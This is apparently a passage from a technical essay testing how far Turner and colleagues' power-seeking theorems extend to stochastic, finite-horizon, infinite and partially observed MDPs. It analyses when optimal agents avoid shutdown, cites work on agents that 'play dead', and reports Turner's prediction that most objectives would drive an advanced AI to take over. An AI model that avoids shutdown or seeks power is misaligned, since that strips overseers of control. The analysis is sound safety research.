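But if the lamp in the left room is on 51% of the time, the left room's RSD no longer has a copy on the right, so the theorem doesn't apply. For independent uniform rewards, the probability that the left door is best is still within 0.0001 of one third.

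Turner and colleagues expect the theorem to apply to many structured environments because these tend to have repeating spatial layouts. For example, if a robot can move reliably around three similar rooms, its RSDs divide into three matching sets. They acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make the matching requirement hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work.

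### Pac-Man with a random ghost

Ofer's example was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost is always moving randomly. Turner and colleagues' argument about immediate death works if the ghosts follow fixed rules.

Suppose going left kills the player at once and leads to one particular game-over state. The resulting RSD has a share of 1 in that state. If the player goes another way, he may die later, but the game-over state includes the positions of all the ghosts, one of which moves randomly. No policy can then guarantee a particular game-over state, so every RSD available after surviving is spread over several states. Relabelling the states can move a share of 1 to another state but can't divide it, so the survival options don't contain a copy of the RSD for immediate death.

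Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply either, because it requires at least two 1-cycles that the player can reach with certainty. Here there is only one, and if the random ghost also affects the configuration at immediate death, there are none.

Ofer concluded that the Pac-Man result depends on the game being sufficiently deterministic. The proof does depend on this. He added that, according to a quick search, the ghosts in the original game move randomly only while they are frightened and can't kill the player, so that game may be close to the deterministic version.

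The difficulty comes partly from how much detail the modeller records in each game-over state. If rewards depended only on the square where the player died, all the game-over states for that square could be treated as one. A player who could reach the square safely and wait there for a ghost would then be certain of ending in that state, and the corollary might apply again.

### Small changes under a fixed prior

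When the theorem doesn't apply, its conclusion may still be true or nearly true. Let τ be the largest share of time we would have to move between states to turn any RSD on an exactly matched list into its counterpart in the real world. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a share τ changes an average reward by at most τ.

The best average in D therefore changes by at most τ, and so does the best average outside D. Whether D contains a best RSD can change only if these two averages were originally within 2τ of each other. As τ approaches 0, the probability that they are this close approaches the probability of an exact tie, which is zero for continuous rewards. So for any fixed continuous prior, a small enough change in the RSDs changes the optimality probabilities only slightly.

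If the prior is also exchangeable, the theorem gives p(D) ≥ p(D′) for the exact list. This list doesn't have to come from an actual MDP, because the proof uses only the vectors. For the real RSDs, p(D) can then fall below p(D′) only by an amount that goes to 0 as τ does.

For shutdown, we can say how small the change is. Suppose shutdown's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the other rewards, and let M be the best average reward available without shutting down. For a given M, shutdown is better with probability 1 − M, so overall

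P(shutdown is best) = 1 − E[M]

Changing the survival RSDs by at most τ changes M by at most τ, so this probability also changes by at most τ. If survival leads to its intended terminal states with 99% probability and somewhere else with 1% probability, the usual figure for shutdown is wrong by at most one percentage point.

### Why some orbits can reverse

The orbit theorem holds for every reward function, including those with ties, but this is no longer true when exact copies are replaced by near-copies. Suppose an agent can shut down or aim for any of ten other terminal states. Whichever of the ten it aims for, it has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that puts it in one of a hundred further terminal states, all equally likely. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best with probability 1/11, to within one part in a million.

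Now give one state a reward of 0 and every other state a reward of 1:

| State with reward 0 | Number of such states | Without accidents | With accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | Survival is better | Survival is better |
| One of the ten targets | 10 | Tie | Tie |
| One of the accident states | 100 | Tie | Shutdown is better |

Without accidents, survival is better than shutdown in one case and ties with it in the rest, but adding accidents makes shutdown better in a hundred cases and leaves survival better in only one. Making accidents rarer doesn't help, because any chance of losing reward breaks the ties in shutdown's favour. Shutdown's advantage in each of these cases is tiny, but the definition of "most" counts every case equally, regardless of the size of the advantage.

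We can recover the original majority by excluding such near-ties. Let ε be the chance of an accident, and consider only orbits in which all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every two differ by more than ε. An accident can lower the value of aiming for a target by at most ε, so if shutdown is strictly best, the gap between rewards means that its reward must exceed each target's by more than ε. Swapping shutdown's reward with any one target's then makes survival strictly better. There are ten targets and so ten such swaps, which means that shutdown is best in at most 1/11 of each of these orbits.

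This argument doesn't require the RSDs to match exactly. It needs only permutations that reverse the agent's choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same condition for decision-making procedures in general. This condition is more flexible than requiring one set of RSDs to contain a copy of another, but we still have to prove that the permutations work in a given world, and they don't work in the orbit with a single 0.

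If all the rewards in an orbit are different, a small enough ε satisfies the spacing requirement. But orbits whose rewards are closer together need a smaller ε, so no single value works for every orbit.

### Later work on similar worlds

There seems to be no published version of the theorem for "almost similar" sets of RSDs, though one may exist somewhere less visible. In the closest later work, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) instead study whether an agent known to shut down in one MDP would still do so in a similar one.

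They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares the structure and rewards of two MDPs without requiring a list of which states correspond. They represent shutdown by a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead".

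A policy plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe state but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the MDP can create such a state, and an agent that used to shut down may then never do so. Near-copies require similar caution, because a small change in transition probabilities can greatly change the RSDs. For example, a tiny chance of escape from a terminal state can completely change the long-run shares, as it did for the state that was hard to leave. The bound in terms of τ applies only when the long-run shares are close.

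Gunter and colleagues compare policies under known reward functions, so their theorem doesn't count how many reward functions favour shutdown.

### Many outcomes but no control

The random ghost may make the survival options very different from a near-copy. In the extreme case, the player can die now in one particular game-over state, or survive for now and end up in one of N others, each with probability 1/N, whatever he does. Surviving then leads to more outcomes than dying does, but still offers only one RSD.

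Immediate death gives the player one state's reward, while survival gives the average of N rewards. If all the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, each option is better with probability one half for any N. Reflecting every reward about the mean turns each case in which death is better into one in which survival is better.

Counting within individual orbits also shows that the conclusion fails in this case, as well as the proof. Suppose there are 1,000 later outcomes. If one game-over state has reward 0 and all the others have 1, immediate death is better for 1,000 reward functions in the orbit and survival for one. If one has reward 1 and the others have 0, survival is better for 1,000 and immediate death for one, so neither option has a majority in every orbit.

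A skewed distribution can favour either side even if we draw the rewards independently. Suppose the density of each reward is 2x between 0 and 1, so that high rewards are more common than low ones. The mean is 2/3, and the probability that a reward is at most x is x². The average of N rewards has an expected square of 4/9 + 1/(18N), which gives

P(immediate death is better) = 5/9 − 1/(18N)

The probability that the shutdown reward exceeds the average of N later rewards is 1/2 for N = 1 and 0.55 for N = 10. As N increases, the average settles near 2/3, and the probability approaches 5/9, the chance that a single draw is above 2/3. Adding outcomes therefore makes survival slightly less likely to be the better choice. If low rewards are more common, with density 2(1 − x), the limit is 4/9, and survival is more likely to be better.

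A stronger skew has a larger effect. Suppose each reward has a 90% chance of being close to 1 and a 10% chance of being close to 0. If there are many later outcomes, a lottery over them is worth about 0.9, so immediate death is better about 90% of the time. An agent that can't influence its future would usually choose a guaranteed outcome, because most outcomes are better than a lottery that includes some worth almost nothing.

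Both actions lead to the same POWER at γ = 1 because a single reward and an average of N rewards have the same expected value. The difference in how often each is optimal comes from the shape of the distribution, as in Turner and colleagues' contrast between means and medians.

### Choosing among lotteries

Survival gains once the player can choose. Suppose he can pick one of several lotteries, each with equal chances over its own separate set of terminal states. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that immediate death is best is 1 minus the expected value of the best lottery:

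| Outcomes in each lottery | One lottery | Two lotteries | Ten lotteries | A hundred lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Each additional lottery across a row helps survival. The lotteries have more outcomes further down a column, which makes them more alike, so the player gains less by choosing between them. A hundred lotteries with a hundred outcomes each cover 10,000 terminal states, but they favour survival less strongly than two terminal states that the player can reach with certainty.

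Having more lotteries to choose from can also overcome the skew. With density 2x and ten outcomes in each lottery, the probability that immediate death is best falls from 0.55 with one lottery to about 0.49 with two and 0.39 with ten.

In most games, a player has partial control over how things end. Suppose he can aim for any of n later terminal states. He reaches his target with probability q, and otherwise ends up in one of the n at random. For independent uniform rewards,

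P(immediate death is best) = 1 − q · n/(n + 1) − (1 − q)/2

With a thousand terminal states, this gives:

| Chance q of controlling the outcome | Probability that immediate death is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

For large n, the probability is close to (1 − q)/2. If q is 0.5, it does not fall below 0.25 even with a million terminal states. The exact-match theorem covers only the last row, but under this prior, avoiding immediate death is more likely than not to be optimal whenever the player has any control.

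## Worlds that end, grow or never repeat

The random ghost limited which ending the player could choose, but the game still reached an ending and stayed there. The theorem about larger sets of cycles compares patterns that go on forever, so it is informative only if the agent settles into one of several such patterns in a finite world. A real agent may have only one long-run pattern available because machines wear out, or none because records keep getting longer.

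### When every policy ends in shutdown

Suppose that at every step, whatever the agent does, an accident sends it to shutdown with probability h, and there is no way back. The agent avoids accidents for t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows, so it eventually shuts down with certainty. "Always in shutdown" is then the only RSD. Under any reward function, all policies therefore have the same average reward, and the theorem can't distinguish between them.

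Discounting still separates the policies. Let x be the reward of shutdown, and let r_t be the reward that a policy would collect at step t if there were no accidents. The policy's value is

x/(1 − γ) + Σ γᵗ(1 − h)ᵗ · E[r_t − x]

The first term is the value of being in shutdown from the beginning. The sum adds the difference in reward at each step, weighted by the chance that no accident has happened yet. Only the sum depends on the policy, and it is the same sum as in the accident-free world with a discount factor of

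γ′ = γ(1 − h)

A constant hazard therefore affects the ranking of policies exactly as a lower discount factor would. If h is 0.001, γ′ can't exceed 0.999, however patient the agent is. If survival is optimal only when γ′ is above some threshold higher than 1 − h, no choice of γ makes it optimal.

The effect depends on how long the agent takes to reach the alternatives to shutdown. In the earlier example with an empty corridor and three other terminal states, survival was optimal with probability 0.75 under average reward. With a hazard of 0.001, that probability can't exceed 0.68 if the corridor takes 100 extra steps, or 0.28 if it takes 1,000. In the eight-state world, where the agent settles within three steps, the effect is negligible. For independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the probability that shutdown is best stays within 0.002 of the original 113/480, so the agent still usually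 avoids shutdown even though the theorem no longer applies.

The hazard may also depend on what the agent does. Suppose the agent receives reward y per step while running, and can spend one step on a repair, with reward z, that lowers the hazard from 0.001 to 0.0001. The repair raises its expected remaining life from 1,000 steps to about 10,000. If y is greater than x and γ is close to 1, the repair is worthwhile unless x − z is more than 8,990 times y − x, which is very rare for rewards between 0 and 1. So the agent can have a strong reason to stay alive longer even though all its policies have the same average reward.

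If the repair lowered the hazard to exactly zero, the agent could run forever, and the theorem would apply again. Under average reward, a hazard of zero is completely different from a hazard of one in a trillion, but under discounting with γ = 0.999 the two are almost equivalent.

### A clock turns cycles into endings

All policies tie in the accident example because every accident leads to the same final state. If the final state instead depends on how the agent got there, policies can have different RSDs even though they all lead to a final state.

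Suppose the agent makes ten moves. On each move, while it is on, it can go to the left room, go to the right room or shut down permanently. After the tenth move, the world stays as it is forever. If the state includes the number of moves so far, no state can repeat before the end. The states form a branching structure whose end points are the only recurrent states, so counting cycles means counting possible endings.

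The number of endings depends on what else the state records:

| What the state records besides the clock | Endings with the agent on | Endings with the agent off | Share of permutations where being on at the end is best | Share where only shutdown on the first move is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current room, or "off" | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0 |
| Current room, or the move on which it shut down | 2 | 10 | 17% | 8.3% |
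| All rooms visited, replaced by "off" at shutdown | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| All rooms visited, kept after shutdown | 1,024 | 1,023 | 50.02% | 0.05% |
| Every action, including ineffective ones after shutdown | 1,024 | 58,025 | 1.7% | 33% |

These shares hold for any set of distinct rewards. The first and third rows have zeros in the last column because the agent can reach the same "off" ending by shutting down later.

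The agent has the same choices in each row, but the result ranges from almost always staying on to almost always being off at the end. The modeller can change the majority by recording more, as when we split the states of Dreamland. In the last row, most of the endings with the agent shut down come from actions that do nothing, as they did when utilities depended on whole histories of actions.

In a deterministic world described this way, each ending is a single state, so any set of endings contains a copy of any separate set that is no larger. Exact matching, which was hard to achieve with random transitions, becomes trivial. But average reward now depends only on the final state. The rewards from the agent's ten moves have zero weight, so this is a poor description of a task that rewards work done along the way.

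A clock also lets a stationary policy wait in the first state of the five-state one-way street for one move and leave on the next. Without a clock, an agent that stayed in a state for one move had to stay there forever. If the agent with a clock has enough moves left to reach the last state, waiting is average-optimal for every reward function, while moving on immediately is still average-optimal for only four fifths of them. With the clock, keeping more endings available is never worse under average reward, as informal accounts of the theorem had suggested.

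Ofer raised a related problem in another exchange with Turner. Suppose we add to any world a log of every action the agent takes, and the log affects nothing else. If the agent has the same number of actions at every step, the states form a regular tree. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER, so the bias towards survival disappears. Ofer found it implausible that adding a log could make this difference.

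Turner replied that the bias does disappear for most reward functions over the new states, because they can reward any sequence of actions directly. But the reward functions from the original world don't depend on the log, and if we consider only those, the agent behaves as before. He also noted that the log has to keep recording actions after the agent's destruction, which a security camera in the room would not do.

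I think this resolves the apparent paradox. The log doesn't change what an agent with given rewards should do. It only adds new permutations, most of which reward distinctions that perhaps nobody cares about.

Counting possible endings does predict behaviour in one case from computer chess. Among programs that score positions at random, those that search deeper consistently beat those that search less deeply, a result known as the Beal effect. The highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the search favours moves that leave more moves available, and having more moves is usually an advantage in chess. Treating the possible positions alike is justified here because the program scores them at random.

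### When the agent never comes back

If the clock never stops, the world needs infinitely many states. The simplest example is a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. Its visit distribution gives state n a discounted count of γⁿ, so its share of discounted time is

(1 − γ)γⁿ

For every γ below 1, these shares add up to 1, but each share approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The first thousand states make up nearly all of the discounted time at γ = 0.99, 63% at γ = 0.999, and only 1% at γ = 0.99999. The limit is a vector of zeros, which isn't a distribution, so there is no RSD.

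The same thing can happen even if the agent is certain to return. Suppose it moves one step left or right with equal probability along an infinite line of states. It returns to its starting state with probability 1, but the expected time between visits is infinite. Its share of discounted time there is about 7% at γ = 0.99 and 0.7% at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Such a state is called null recurrent. A recurrent state with a finite expected return time is called positive recurrent, and it keeps a positive long-run share. This distinction doesn't arise in a finite world, where every recurrent state is positive recurrent.

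Much of the theory for infinite worlds has to assume some form of recurrence. One standard method finds the best long-run frequencies by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity within a polytope. According to *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* (2021), a large part of this theory relies on policies that produce positive recurrent chains.

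Without an RSD, we can't calculate average reward as an inner product with the rewards. If every state of the counter has reward 1, the average reward is 1, but the inner product with a vector of zeros is 0. The average may not even exist. Suppose the counter's rewards alternate between long blocks of 1s and 0s, each block twice as long as the one before. The running average then keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds. The rescaled discounted value doesn't converge either.

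### An infinite world with no best policy

Even when each policy has an average reward, there may be no best policy. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Puterman's textbook. The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i, the agent can move to the next state and receive 0, or stay and receive 1 − 1/i.

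A stationary policy either stops in some state i, for an average of 1 − 1/i, or keeps moving forever, for an average of 0. Stopping one state later is always slightly better, so the averages get as close to 1 as we like but never reach it. A policy that remembers its history can reach an average of 1 by staying in state i for i steps before moving on, so that the zeros become increasingly rare. Xia and colleagues note that in other infinite worlds, even policies with memory may fail to reach the best possible average.

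They explain the failure as a jump in the average reward between policies that are close to each other. They count two policies as close if they choose the same actions in a long initial run of states. A policy that always moves on averages 0, but one that agrees with it for the first 999 states and then stops averages 0.999. They prove that an optimal stationary policy exists if the average reward changes continuously with the policy. They apply this result to queues that rarely get extremely long, so a policy's actions at those lengths hardly affect the average.

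Now suppose we add a shutdown state that the agent can enter from state 1. If shutdown has reward 0.999, stopping anywhere beyond state 1,000 is better than shutting down, but there is still no best place to stop. Neither shutdown nor survival contains a best RSD, so Turner and colleagues' average optimality probability is 0 for both, even though survival is better. If shutdown has reward 1, entering it is optimal and no other stationary policy matches it.

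At a fixed discount factor γ below 1, this world has an optimal policy. Without the shutdown state, the agent should stop at about the tenth state if γ is 0.99 and at about the hundredth if γ is 0.9999. But the stopping point moves further out as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

Some conditions guarantee that an infinite world has an average-optimal policy, but the older ones are of little help with shutdown. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2012) reports that under all the sufficient conditions then known, the best achievable average reward is the same from every state. An agent in a terminal shutdown state can only receive the shutdown reward, so under these conditions no other state would allow a better average, and entering shutdown would never reduce the best average the agent could achieve. The conditions therefore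 exclude the worlds in which an agent that maximises average reward has a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Counting infinitely many reward functions

The orbit theorem compares two numbers, and the comparison fails when both are infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many terminal states, numbered from 1, and one of them has reward 1 while the rest have 0. One action lets the agent choose any state whose number is a multiple of ten, and another lets it choose any of the remaining states. We can pair the members of the two sets one to one, so equally many placements of the reward favour each action, even though the second set contains nine of every ten states.

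We could instead compare the first N states and let N grow, which gives the second action a share of nine tenths. But this share depends on the order in which we list the states. If we alternated between multiples of ten and other numbers, the share would be one half, even though every state would still appear exactly once. No probability distribution gives infinitely many numbered states the same positive probability, so we need some other measure, and the transitions don't provide one.

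Each state's reward can still be drawn independently. As the number of other terminal states grows, the probability that shutdown is best goes to 0. If there are infinitely many others and the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 some state has a higher reward than shutdown. But another state always has a higher reward than that one, so again there is no optimal policy. If each reward is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, infinitely many states have reward 1, and shutdown ties for best with probability 1/2.

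Turner has said that he doubts the results need a finite set of options, but that it isn't clear how to define non-domination for an infinite one. He defends the restriction by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes. That is reasonable for planning, but it makes the count depend on which outcomes the agent considers as well as on the world.

### Wear, fuel, records and hidden states

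A physical machine resembles each of these worlds in some way. Its parts wear out, so without repairs every policy ends in a breakdown. If it burns fuel that nobody replaces, it can never return to a state with a fuller tank. If it adds to a log, each new entry puts it in a state it has never visited.

Any real computer has finitely many states, but there are too many for this to help much. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about eight billion possible memory states. Left alone, a deterministic machine must eventually repeat one of them, but it could wear out long before that. RSDs describe what matters to the agent only if it settles into a pattern well within its effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ′) steps.

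Under partial observation, an agent can't choose between states that it can't tell apart. Suppose survival leads to a hall with ten randomly arranged doors, each leading to a different terminal state. If the doors have labels, the agent can pick the best state. If they don't, every door gives the same lottery over the ten states, so survival offers only one option. For independent uniform rewards, the probability that immediate shutdown is best is 0.09 with labels and 0.50 without them. If the agent has an even chance of finding the labels readable, the probability is about 0.30. We would get the same figures if the agent could see everything but had only partial control.

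An agent with a memory may be able to look around before it commits itself, and if it can do so safely, the delay doesn't affect its average reward. A common model treats the agent's belief, meaning its probabilities for the hidden states, as the state of a larger MDP. But even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, so the larger MDP is usually infinite. Its rewards aren't independent either, since the reward of each belief is an average of the rewards of the hidden states. Permuting rewards freely among beliefs would produce reward functions that don't correspond to any in the original MDP.

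### When a coarse model is enough

We can still analyse one decision without modelling the world in full detail. Suppose a delivery robot can switch itself off for good or go to one of three stations, each at most ten minutes away. Each minute, it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down permanently, which we treat as the same state as being switched off. An exact model would include the robot's wear, its memory and the position of every parcel. A coarse model has a start, a shutdown state and three stations where the robot can stay.

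The coarse model leaves out the journey and the breakdowns. With γ close to 1, the journey takes up at most about 0.00001 of the robot's effective discounted time. If rewards are independent and uniform, the earlier argument about small changes shows that the coarse model's figure of one quarter for shutdown is off by at most about 0.00001. The breakdowns don't matter because the hazard is the same at every station and the robot settles long before it is likely to break down.

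The coarse model has to preserve several things for this to work:

- **Transitions.** All the detailed states that we merge must have nearly the same chances of leading to each of the other merged states, for each choice the robot can make.
- **Irreversibility.** If the far station is beyond the range of a return trip, a model without battery charge would wrongly show that the robot can come back. A model that merged "off for the night" with "scrapped" would make the opposite mistake.
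- **Time.** The robot must settle well before wear or discounting matters, unless the model includes them.
- **Observation.** The robot must be able to tell the merged states apart when it chooses between them.
- **Rewards.** Detailed states that we merge must have nearly the same reward under every reward function we want to count.

The condition on rewards is the hardest to check. Turner has argued that the modeller can't just choose whichever states give the desired answer. Once we know how an agent represents states and actions, the real dynamics determine the MDP. Someone who claims that Pac-Man has an enormous number of different "game over" states is then making a testable claim about the agent's inputs. This rules out inventing states that the agent couldn't distinguish, but an agent may receive many details that its reward function ignores. For example, a camera image can show every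 scratch on a parcel even though the reward depends only on whether the parcel arrived.

### What Turner and colleagues claim about real environments

In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues write that many real-world environments have symmetries that give agents an incentive to seek power. They make no claim about when AI systems might start to seek power on a large scale, and they say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would do so.

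The paper expects its key conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies in finite MDPs. In his dissertation, Turner states that they do and refers the reader to the next chapter. He also predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

That chapter presents Turner's work with Tadepalli on decision-making procedures that one can redirect by changing a parameter. They start by acknowledging that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. In the dissertation, Turner applies the approach to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, distinguishing between the full state of the game and the screen the player sees. The chapter therefore addresses partial observation and imperfect agents, but its orbits still consist of permutations of a finite number of items, so it doesn't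 provide a way to count in an infinite world.

Both the paper and the dissertation also suggest that more complex environments probably give agents stronger incentives to seek power. The ten-move example is a reason for caution, because recording the rooms visited made the agent more likely to stay on, but recording the time of shutdown made it less likely to.
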